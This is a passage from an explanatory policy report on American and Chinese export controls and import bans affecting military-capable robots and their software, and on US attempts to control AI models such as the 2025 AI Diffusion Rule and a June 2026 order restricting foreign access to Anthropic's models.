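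An army can stop the data transfers by keeping the robot offline, but it then has to install updates itself and still depends on the manufacturer to write them. Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, warns in *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* that a foreign maker could also withhold updates, switch a robot off remotely or take control of it. Alden gives no example of a maker doing so, but manufacturers already decide where some functions work, as Unitree does with the Go2's 4G connection.

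Robots designed for security work can also have security flaws. In October 2025 INCIBE-CERT, a Spanish cybersecurity centre, disclosed several significant flaws in a quadruped that allied forces use to guard perimeters and carry out reconnaissance. According to the survey, the robot's ROS 2 software often ran without authentication by default, so someone who got hold of the robot might have been able to access its controls and data.

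The risk also depends on the buyer. The Chinese military can buy from Chinese companies that its government regulates. The United States can pay more for American machines. A small state without a robot industry has a harder choice, because the cheapest capable robots come from China, and the Chinese government might side with that state's enemy in a war.

### The ban on new foreign models

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American agency that approves devices that emit radio signals, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. The list covers equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the agency cannot add to the list on its own initiative. A group of officials convened by the White House had sent its findings the day before, and the FCC had to act on them.

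Most electronic devices need authorisation from the FCC before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States, and new equipment on the FCC's Covered List cannot get it. The list started in March 2021 with Huawei and four other Chinese companies. Since December 2025 it has also covered whole categories of foreign-made goods, beginning with drones and home routers. The FCC added mobile robots on the same day as power inverters, which convert current for solar panels and batteries.

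The definition of an advanced robotic device, which Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* gives in full, is very broad. The machine must be able to move on the ground and operate at a distance from a person. It must weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station. It must also have

- a sensor that can perceive its surroundings;
- a wired or wireless connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, far less than a typical home connection;
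- software that controls its navigation, data collection or remote operation, including the weights of any AI model, whether they run on the robot or elsewhere.

The American definition covers humanoids, robot dogs, warehouse carts, delivery robots and many robot vacuum cleaners. It excludes cars and other connected vehicles, trains, aircraft, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms. China's export thresholds, by contrast, exempt humanoids and probably leave out the Go2 robot dog.

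A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it passes a test borrowed from the rules on federal purchasing. The manufacturer must make it in the United States, and American components must account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components:

c_US / c_total > 0.65

where c_US is the cost of the American components and c_total the cost of all of them. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. If a robot's parts cost $10,000, less than $3,500 of that can go on foreign ones now, and less than $2,500 after the change. Sidley points out that parts from allied countries count as foreign, so a Japanese gearbox counts against a robot as much as a Chinese one. The nationality of the company makes no difference. An American firm that builds its robots abroad falls under the ban, while a Chinese firm with a factory and enough suppliers in the United States would not.

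Lawyers disagree about a possible loophole that would let a company assemble a robot in the United States almost entirely from Chinese parts and sell it freely. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* reads the purchasing rules as waiving the component test for commercially available off-the-shelf goods, which would create the loophole. Alden argues that this waiver applies only when the government is buying.

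### Older models and exceptions

The ban applies only to new models. Shops can still import and sell any robot the FCC authorised before 28 July, and owners can keep using theirs. The G1, the humanoid that sent data to Chinese servers, is therefore still on sale in the United States.

The FCC also had to waive its own rules to keep these older robots secure. Since December 2025, those rules had blocked changes to equipment on the Covered List, including security patches. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows already authorised robots to receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029. Hardware changes need separate permission, which the FCC first granted for a robot in October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*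 reports that Intel received this permission for its foreign-made factory robots.

The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, can exempt a new model or a whole class of robots. An applicant must disclose its owners, list the robot's parts and their countries of origin, and explain why it doesn't build the robot in the United States. It must also submit a dated plan for moving production there, with figures for investment and hiring. Applications close on 1 January 2028.

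The department had not exempted any robots by August 2026, according to Allen, Egan and colleagues in *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*. It had moved faster on routers, with 17 approvals in about three months. Morrison Foerster thinks an applicant that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers is very unlikely to succeed, whatever it promises to build in America. Approvals in other categories have gone mostly to companies from the United States and allied countries.

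The listing does not affect purchases by the federal government, so under this rule a federal agency can buy a new Chinese robot dog but an American household cannot. A separate list largely bars the Pentagon from buying such robots.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to publish a list of "Chinese military companies" every year until 2030. A company qualifies if it operates directly or indirectly in the United States and either has sufficient connections to the PLA or contributes to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion". This is the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces.

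The Pentagon announced a new version of its 1260H list of Chinese military companies on 13 February 2026, then withdrew it without an official explanation, according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List*. It released another version in June. DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026) found the two almost identical, except that two Chinese memory-chip makers stayed on the June list. The June list has 188 entries, up from 134 in 2025, and the additions include Unitree (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026)).

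A company can be on the list without having supplied weapons. DLA Piper reports that the Pentagon counted many companies as contributors to military-civil fusion because they had state research support or were "Little Giants". Unitree is a Little Giant, but so are many companies with no known military business, so the listing adds little to the public evidence of Unitree's military links.

Courts have also found fault with the Pentagon's listings. In November 2026 the Pentagon removed the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec under a court order, five months after listing it. The judge found that officials had confused the share of a fund's money invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi that the fund owned, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026). In August an appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the listing of the drone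 maker DJI (Chu, 2026, *US appeals court's order to reconsider DJI’s Pentagon listing*). Neither ruling concerns Unitree, but both are good reasons to check the evidence behind a listing before relying on it.

A listing has limited direct effects. It does not impose sanctions or forbid ordinary trade, as Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) explains, so an American university may still buy a Unitree robot. Since 30 June 2026, however, the Pentagon has not been allowed to buy from listed companies, and a ban on buying their products indirectly is due a year later. The US Army could therefore no longer buy from Unitree with only a waiver from buy-American rules, like the one it obtained in 2023.

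The indirect effects could matter more. Americans can still export to a listed company, but they should treat the listing as a warning sign and check whether the goods are going to a military user. If they are, the exporter may need a licence. The Treasury could also put the company on a separate list that bars Americans from trading its shares.

### China's objections

China called the Pentagon's list "discriminatory", and some of the companies on it threatened to sue, according to The National's *Chinese tech giants push back against US military designations* (2026). China responded more strongly to the FCC's ban. Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美FCC先进机器人禁令* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry accused the United States of claiming to treat all countries alike while in substance discriminating against Chinese companies. The ministry demanded that the United States withdraw the ban and threatened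 to retaliate. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said protectionism "does not make the U.S. more competitive" and would hurt American companies and consumers (*China fumes as US moves to restrict foreign-made robots, power inverters* (2026)).

The charge of discrimination is largely right about the ban's purpose, though not its wording. American lawyers also see the ban as aimed at China. Chi (2026), in *FCC's ban on imports of Chinese advanced robots, power inverters*, writes that the FCC is expected to exempt many suppliers from other countries. A government may have good reasons to treat a rival's robots differently, but the ban's neutral wording hides that it is doing so.

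Supporters of the ban accept that it is partly protectionist. Alden argues that no American company could sensibly invest in a cheap, open humanoid while competing with subsidised Chinese production, and that closing the market creates demand for an "American Unitree". The government's stated reasons, quoted in Engadget's *The US is banning foreign-made humanoid robots and power inverters*, include "US military dominance" and the need for a secure domestic supply chain.

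The ban's design fits these industrial aims better than it fits the security findings. The share of American parts in a robot does not affect where its software sends data. A robot built in Ohio from American parts could pass the test while running foreign software, and a well-secured Swiss inspection robot would fail it. The Department of War asks about the origin of software only when a maker applies for an exemption for a robot that has failed the test.

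The US government could have followed a narrower model, the Commerce Department's rule on connected cars, which Sidley identifies as the closest comparison. That rule applies to vehicles and parts linked to China or Russia and takes effect in stages. A similar rule for robots would have dealt with the fear of Chinese spying without shutting out allied countries.

The best argument for the broad ban is Alden's claim that acting now is much cheaper than replacing millions of robots later. Alden also argues that requiring data to be stored in the United States would not stop a foreign maker from controlling a robot remotely. Both points are reasonable, but they support a ban on robots that a hostile government could access, which is a narrower group than all foreign-made robots.

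### The cost to American laboratories

American researchers and startups rely overwhelmingly on Unitree humanoids because, according to Alden, no other humanoid on the market has an open platform for developers.

The immediate disruption should be small, because laboratories can still buy existing models and can import up to 4,000 of each new model for testing and development. The FCC has proposed cutting that limit to 40. This would still be plenty for most university groups, but a company that wanted hundreds of robots to collect training data would need special permission or have to use older models.

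The ban's long-term harm depends on whether American alternatives appear. In *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), the robotics adviser Georg Stieler warns that the ban could cut researchers off from future low-cost Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. He notes that after years of restrictions on DJI, the United States still has no competitive mass-market maker of consumer drones. American robot makers also depend on imported motors, gears, batteries and sensors. China produces more than 90% of the strongest permanent magnets, so it has an obvious way to retaliate beyond its bans on supplying named American companies.

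Evan Beard, chief executive of the American manufacturer Standard Bots, welcomed the ban, which could weaken his competitors, and said his company had lobbied for this kind of action. The ban's opponents have interests too. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, estimates that the FCC's Covered List actions in 2026 could cost $5.3 billion over five years. That figure covers all the categories added that year, so it doesn't show what the robot ban alone would cost.

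### Who can still buy a Unitree robot?

The effect of the two American measures depends on the buyer.

| Buyer | New Unitree model | G1 humanoid, already authorised |
|---|---|---|
| American household or company | No, unless the Department of War grants an exemption | Yes |
| American laboratory | Yes, for testing and development, up to the import limit | Yes |
| Pentagon | No direct purchases since 30 June 2026 | No direct purchases since 30 June 2026 |
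| Other federal agencies | Yes, though other purchasing rules may apply | Yes, though other purchasing rules may apply |
| PLA | Yes | Yes |
| Other foreign armies | Yes, but some models will need a Chinese export licence | Yes |

Neither measure restricts sales outside the United States. The PLA can buy robots at home, and other armies can order them from China or a reseller. Those exports need a licence only if Chinese law requires one.

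The measures could in theory weaken Chinese manufacturers by reducing their sales. Rueben Scriven of the market research firm Interact Analysis expects the short-term effect to be limited, because most Chinese humanoid makers have not entered the American market and are expanding mainly in the Asia-Pacific region. The warning to American exporters is more directly related to military supply, but it would slow Unitree only if the company needed an American part it could not replace.

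If the ban works as its supporters hope, it will increase the supply of military robots. A successful "American Unitree" would give the US Army the cheap domestic supplier it lacked in 2023.

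## Can controls reach software that is already public?

Export controls mostly do not cover public software. American and Wassenaar rules exclude published code, and China's control list made the same exception in 2024. Governments can still control code that a company keeps private, and the United States also controls the work of engineers who adapt public code for a foreign army. A software licence could forbid military use, but armies are hard to sue, and the main robotics projects have not adopted such licences.

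### What counts as published

The Wassenaar lists do not control software or technology "in the public domain", which they define as available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as such a restriction. ROS 2 is therefore in the public domain for export-control purposes, even though its authors own the copyright and license the software under Apache 2.0.

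The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations use nearly the same test. Unclassified software or technology counts as published once the public can obtain it and is free to pass it on. Posting it on an open website, placing it in a public library or handing it out at an open conference is enough.

Published material is not subject to these regulations, so it is exempt from the department's list of controlled items and, generally, from its end-use controls too. Students at the Harbin Institute of Technology can therefore still download ROS 2 from a public server, even though the institute is on the Entity List.

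The exceptions are narrow. Developers who publish encryption software must also make its source code public. They must notify the government if the encryption is non-standard, but ROS 2's security functions use standard methods. Since 2020 the regulations have also covered files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame.

The gun rule shows that the United States can control a particular kind of published file. Robotics software would be harder to control because a navigation package has thousands of uses, unlike a gun file, which has one obvious use. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the constitutional right to free speech protects source code. The government can still regulate code, but it has to justify doing so.

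In 2019, GitHub responded to American sanctions by restricting private repositories for users in Iran, Syria and Crimea, but it left public repositories open.

### ROS, a private module and a hired engineer

Anyone may upload a new version of ROS 2 to a public repository, or download it from one, without an American export licence. The same applies to the data recorder that the US Army published in 2020. But it doesn't apply to all of the code in ROS-M, the military registry of ROS packages, because code that only approved developers can obtain is unpublished, even if it works with ROS.

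If an American company builds a driving module on ROS 2 for a foreign army's armed vehicle and keeps the code private, as the Apache 2.0 licence allows, the module is controlled even though ROS 2 is not. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover software directly related to armed vehicles. For many unarmed military vehicles, the Commerce Department controls specially designed software under entry 0D606 and requires a licence to export it to almost every country except Canada.

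A company can generally remove a module from the Commerce Department's export rules by publishing it, if it owns the code and no contract forbids publication. The State Department is stricter about material under ITAR and holds that the first publication needs approval. In 2013 it told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down its designs for printable guns, which led to years of litigation.

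American controls reach furthest over paid engineering help. ITAR requires approval for "defense services", which include helping foreigners to design, test, repair or operate military equipment. This applies even if everything the engineer uses is in the public domain. An American who adapts ROS 2 to a foreign army's armed robot therefore needs approval, even though the army could download every file itself. The Wassenaar lists have no category for defense services.

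A control on services makes sense because much of the work is fitting separately written programs to a particular machine. But it applies only to people under American jurisdiction, and the authorities can enforce it only if they find out about the contract. It also doesn't affect work done without American consultants, such as the swarm that the PLA's defence university flew with ROS.

### China's entries for software and technology

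China's new rules cover software more extensively than the older lists do. Announcement No. 63 adds two entries to the country's control list, both for items "specially designed" for all types of legged robots. Entry 2D905 covers four kinds of software.

| Entry | Software | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 2D905.a | Robot operating systems | Connect a robot's sensors, programs and motors |
| 2D905.b | Virtual simulation systems | Model a robot for testing and training |
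| 2D905.c | Cloud–edge–device platforms | Divide work between remote servers, nearby computers and the robot |
| 2D905.d | Data-collection and model-training systems | Record robots or their operators and train AI models on the results |

Entry 2E905 covers ten technologies, meaning the knowledge needed to develop, make or use something:

- design of robot arms
- dexterous hands
- intelligent flexible joints
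- sensors that combine several types of measurement
- fusion of data from different types of sensor
- control of movement and manipulation
- task decision-making
- interaction between people and robots
- positioning and navigation
- coordinated work by groups of robots

Neither entry has a performance threshold. Under the general notes to China's 2024 dual-use control list, an entry without technical limits covers every variety of the item, so the controls could cover a simulator for a toy-sized robot dog as well as one for the B2. Gao Junyao, the Beijing robotics researcher, gave a narrower rationale, telling China National Radio that software and technology above a certain level of capability could be converted for military products. The announcement doesn't set that level.

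The announcement exempts the control of movement and manipulation in basic research. The general notes already exempt all technology in basic scientific research, so the extra note may be redundant, or it may imply that the other nine technologies have no such exemption. Either way it helps few engineers, because the list defines basic research as work that seeks new knowledge and has essentially no specific practical goal. A project to make a robot open doors would probably not qualify.

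### What is "specially designed" for a legged robot?

The phrase "specially designed for all types of legged robots" could mean software that works on every type, which would leave out a program written only for quadrupeds. It more probably means software for a legged robot of any type. Stan reads it this way, as does Yicai's *机器人出口管制将实施，宇树等相关概念股走弱* (2026), and the first reading would exempt most of the software that the rule seems meant to control.

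General-purpose code should fall outside the entries on either reading. The 2024 list describes a specially designed item as one developed for a particular purpose, with unique properties. Its example is missile equipment with no other function or use. ROS 2, Gazebo and Nav2 all work with wheeled robots, so they would not count as specially designed, even if a Chinese company sold a private version abroad. Entry 2D905.a uses the ordinary Chinese term for a robot operating system, but the similar name does not make ROS a controlled item.

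Add-ons are harder cases. A company might write a private package that connects ROS 2 to the joints of its own quadruped. The package is useless without a legged robot, so it could need a licence even though ROS 2 does not. The definition of "specially designed" in American rules excludes software that its developers intended for both controlled and uncontrolled products, but the Chinese notes contain nothing so explicit.

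A trained walking policy is also difficult to classify. It is software, but it isn't clearly any of the four kinds in 2D905. 2E905 covers movement control, but it applies to knowledge. The general notes count models, formulas and engineering designs stored on a disk as technical data, so the authorities could treat the policy's learned parameters as technology, though the announcement doesn't settle this.

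### Why humanoid software is covered

Most finished humanoids are exempt, but the exemption is in a note to the entry for complete robots. The software and technology entries have no such note, and the announcement defines a legged robot as one that moves on one or more legs, so those entries cover humanoid software and technology. Caixin reports this correctly but wrongly treats ordinary humanoids as controlled hardware.

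There is a technical argument for this difference. The same methods train humanoids and quadrupeds to keep their balance, and both use much the same navigation software. A foreign army could learn more from a company's training system than from a few finished robots. China may also want to keep knowledge of how to build humanoids within the country, though the ministry has not said so.

This difference creates a practical problem because every humanoid ships with software. For a controlled robot, the export licence also covers the minimum technology the customer needs to install, run, maintain and repair it. An exempt humanoid needs no licence, so no licence covers its manuals, training or technical support. The ministry presumably did not intend to exempt the robot and then block its instructions, but exporters will want that confirmed.

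UBTech, a Chinese humanoid maker, said on 1 December that the rules had no direct effect on its business and products as a whole. Huxiu's *出口管制来了，宇树们的海外生意还好做吗？* (2026) is more cautious, saying companies should assess a humanoid and its software separately. Updates could be a particular burden. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun warn that export controls directly affect remote updates (陈, 原 and 李, *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）*, 2026). According to Huxiu, the ministry normally has up to 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide on a licence, which is a long time to wait for a security patch.

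### Does China exempt public code?

The general notes of 2024, which are very similar to Wassenaar's, exempt public-domain software and technology, as well as software sold freely at retail for customers to install without much help. Software or technology is in the public domain if it is already in public use and can be used more widely without restriction, even if it is copyrighted.

The new entries join this list on 29 December. If the updated list keeps the notes, the development kits and training code that Unitree has already published should remain free of control. Even if it drops the notes, a licensing rule could not recall the copies that people around the world already have.

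The notes exempt what is already public, but neither they nor the announcement explains whether a company needs a licence to publish private code for the first time. A cautious company might delay its next release until the ministry clarifies this. Foreign developers would keep the old versions and could improve them, but they would not get Unitree's later work.

Lawyers have not settled whether controls can reach software that is already public. 刘, 蒋 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 企业出海（三）*, explain that China controls technology exports through two overlapping systems, one based on a catalogue of restricted technologies and the other on the dual-use list. In their experience, officials increasingly look at whether a technical capability has moved abroad, and less at whether a disk or file has crossed the border. Giving a foreign company model weights, algorithm modules or a training framework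 could therefore count as an export.

刘 and colleagues wrote before the robot rules and do not discuss publicly released code. Their test and the public-domain exemption could lead to opposite results for a public release, which moves a capability abroad more completely than any private contract but also makes the code public. Huxiu notes that Unitree and other robot makers expand abroad through open development platforms, software licensing and joint research, and says these arrangements now need closer review. Private licensing and joint research carry the clearer risk, because both have an identifiable foreign recipient.

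People who provide services related to exempt code may still be subject to export controls. The Chinese list's definition of technology includes consulting, training and sending skilled workers abroad. For rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, China went further. Its Announcement No. 62 of 2025 required a licence even for uncontrolled technology or services if the exporter knew they would substantially help rare-earth production abroad. China has suspended that measure until 10 November 2026, according to JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. The robot announcement has no such clause, but the rare-earth notice relied on general provisions of China's export-control law that are not specific to metals.

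Adding software to an export control list can also cut off some buyers completely. *中国出口管制的常态化演进* (蒋, 熊 and 时, 2026) reports that in January 2026 China banned exports of all dual-use items to Japanese military users and for Japanese military purposes. Unless China lifts the ban, Chinese companies will not be allowed to supply controlled robot software to Japan's forces from 29 December, though Japanese engineers can still download ROS 2.

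### Could a licence forbid military use?

A copyright owner can set conditions on the use of its code, so a project could in principle release robot software to everyone except armies. The result would not be open source under the usual definition. The Open Source Initiative, the American non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition, approves only licences that allow use in every "field of endeavor" and do not discriminate against persons or groups.

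The main purpose of the rule on fields of use was to stop licences from excluding businesses. It also keeps software easy to combine. A robot may use hundreds of packages, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, a company would have to check them all before selling a machine to a fire brigade or a coastguard. According to the initiative's commentary, a licence may remind users to obey export controls but may not include them in its own terms, because they would then bind people in countries with different laws.

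Responsible-use licences reject this principle. The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), used mainly for AI models, let people use, modify and share the work but forbid certain uses. Anyone who passes on the work must pass on the restrictions too. The Hippocratic License, written for ordinary software, offers an optional clause against military activities. Meta also barred military use in the terms for its Llama language models.

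Llama shows how weak such a ban can be. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta called this unauthorised, but the researchers already had the weights. The same month Meta allowed American national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama, so the ban now applied to some militaries and not others.

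No court is publicly known to have enforced a responsible-use licence against a military user. The legal basis for doing so is sound enough, since an American appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case about model-railway software, that copyright law can be used to enforce the conditions of an open-source licence. But enforcing a licence against a military is difficult. A copyright owner cannot get a court order stopping the US government from using its work and can only claim money. When the US Navy copied a German company's 3D graphics software far beyond what it had paid for, the company claimed many millions of dollars and won $154,400. A foreign army may be immune from the suit, and the developer would first have to learn what software was running on the army's robots.

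A ban on military use could also weaken the export exemption. Under the American test, code still counts as published as long as people may pass it on freely, so a limit on use alone would probably not affect the exemption. The Chinese definition, however, refers to unrestricted use. Code that armies may not use arguably fails that condition, so a Chinese developer who bans military use could need an export licence for the software.

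### What robotics projects have decided

The large projects have kept open licences, regardless of their developers' views on war. ROS 2 remains under Apache 2.0, although a contributor publicly complained about the Army's use of it and Open Robotics signed the 2022 pledge. PX4, the autopilot on the German university's drones, has a similarly permissive licence, and American military drone programmes have used it openly. Unitree calls itself a civilian company, but it releases much of its code under the BSD licence, which does not restrict military use.

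ArduPilot has gone furthest, with a code of conduct against weaponisation, but it binds only people who take part in the project. The developers would now struggle to ban military use by everyone else, because ArduPilot's licence, the GNU General Public License, forbids adding further restrictions. They would need the consent of everyone who owns part of the code, or would have to rewrite the parts whose owners refused.

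ROS 2's maintainers could more easily put new terms on future versions, because Apache 2.0 allows it. But they cannot revoke the permission they have already given. An army or one of its suppliers could maintain the last open version itself, and civilian companies might well help in order to avoid the new terms.

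## How do controls on AI models differ from controls on robots?

Controls on robots cover machines that someone has to build and ship, while controls on AI models cover files or online services. The United States has tried to control models twice. It never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, and in June 2026 it withdrew an order against the AI company Anthropic after 18 days. Neither measure restricted the robot models that anyone can download.

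### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule dealt mainly with advanced chips, but it also added model weights to the Commerce Department's control list, under entry 4E091. The entry covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It excluded models whose weights the public could freely download, as the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains.

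*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, would have required American developers to get a licence before sending controlled model weights abroad. Companies from a group of close allies could have received the weights without a licence if they stored them in a secure data centre. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on controlled American chips and fine-tuned copies of controlled models.

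The rule did not stop foreigners from using a model over the internet. Its guidelines for approved foreign data centres allowed access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send requests to a model and receive answers. The data centres could also fine-tune a controlled model, using up to 25% as many operations as its original training took.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two days before that deadline, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it only in November 2026 and states that it had "never been enforced". Nobody therefore has practical experience of how well a control on weights works.

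### Would a robot model reach the threshold?

A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a neural network is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, the trained numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens, the small pieces into which the training data are divided. Each token needs about two operations per parameter to pass through the network, a multiplication and an addition. It needs about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

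NVIDIA's downloadable robot model GR00T N1.7 has three billion parameters. If its training used a trillion (10^12) tokens, the total would be

C ≈ 6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^22

which is more than 5,500 times below the threshold. The parameter count is real, but the token count is an assumption. It may be too low, because developers often start with a network that has already learned from text and images, and that earlier training should count too. But even with a hundred times as many tokens, the model would be about 55 times below the threshold. Runway's Praxis-1, which has 27 billion parameters, would need about 620 trillion tokens to reach it.

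Walking policies are much further below the threshold. If a gaming card performs 10^14 operations a second, a 15-minute training run uses 9 × 10^16 operations, about a billionth of the threshold.

Lowering the threshold enough to include GR00T would also bring in many models that have nothing to do with robots. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train by the same formula, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The number of operations is a rough guide to a model's general ability, but it does not show whether the model controls a robot or writes text.

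### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from wide release because of its hacking abilities. On 9 June 2026 the company released Fable 5, a public version with cybersecurity safeguards. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including foreign nationals working for Anthropic in the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026).

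The government believed there was a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic replied that the method had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). But the letter to Anthropic applied to every foreigner.

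Lutnick gave two legal grounds for the controls, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Commerce Department had never used this power, according to an expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Military intelligence use is a reasonable concern for a model with hacking abilities, but it does not explain why ordinary users in countries such as Canada, including office workers, should need a licence.

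On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong users. Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

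### Is remote access an export?

When someone abroad queries a hosted model, they receive an answer, but the weights stay on the developer's server. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security long held that this kind of access was not an export, including in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A company could let foreigners use software on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

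Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the fullest case against the June order. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if it amounts to a "release". The bureau explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or source code.

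The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. This is a good legal argument, but it does not stop people from copying models through distillation. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models in this way.

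Rozenshtein considers another argument for the government, that a model's individual answer could be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets a model to write code for a missile guidance system. The argument works well for that answer, but it supports blocking only dangerous answers, not all foreign use. To justify a complete ban, the government would have to show that the developer's filters do not work.

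Anthropic might also have invoked the exclusion for published software, which keeps ROS 2 outside American export controls. That defence would have been weak, because the public could use Fable but could not obtain its weights or pass them on.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items, though its sponsors are mainly concerned with Chinese companies renting advanced chips. At the end of July the Senate had not yet voted on it, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

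Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power in June. The bill is only moderate evidence of that, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief that supports the bill, says the bill would "clarify" the bureau's authority. The bureau's own past opinions are stronger evidence, and overall the critics have the better argument.

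No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers under several laws, including the Export Control Reform Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

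### After the withdrawal

The government has not given up the power it claimed. At a congressional hearing in July, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said no other department had needed to approve the letter. He added that AI companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). Members of both parties questioned whether the bureau should rely on such measures instead of general rules.

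In August the White House completed a voluntary scheme under which developers can show the government new models before releasing them. The scheme leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told AI companies they were considering adding these models.

The November rule that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule also restricts remote access, but to chips rather than models. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will supply firms based in China or certain other countries with more computing power than roughly 750 of NVIDIA's H100 chips provide. Because the licence is for shipping the chips, the rule avoids the dispute over whether remote access is an export. It could slow a Chinese company that wants to train a very large model, but it will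 make little difference to one training a walking policy on a gaming graphics card.

An order like the one in June doesn't depend on a compute threshold, so it could name a robot model. The obvious candidates would be models that run only on their developers' servers, such as the latest ones from Physical Intelligence. The government would have to explain why a model that folds laundry or moves boxes is essential to national security, and the regulation on military intelligence wouldn't fit well. GR00T and Praxis-1 would be even harder to control because their weights are already public.

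### Robots and models compared

The table separates models that run on the developer's server from models that anyone can download, because controls affect them very differently.

| | Robot | Hosted closed model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is controlled | The machine, and sometimes its parts and software | The weights, or access to the model | Usually nothing once the weights are public |
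| What triggers the control | Physical performance, or the buyer | Training operations, or a letter naming the model | No trigger in either US measure |
| Cost of another copy | From $1,600 for a Unitree Go2 | Almost nothing for someone with the weights | Almost nothing |
| Visibility at a border | High | Very low | Very low |
| Who can cut off a user afterwards | Sometimes the maker, if the robot is online | The developer | Nobody |
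| Ease of designing around the control | Moderate | High if a good alternative exists | No need |
| Harm to civilian research | Delays and higher costs | Sudden loss of access | Little, unless governments restrict publication |

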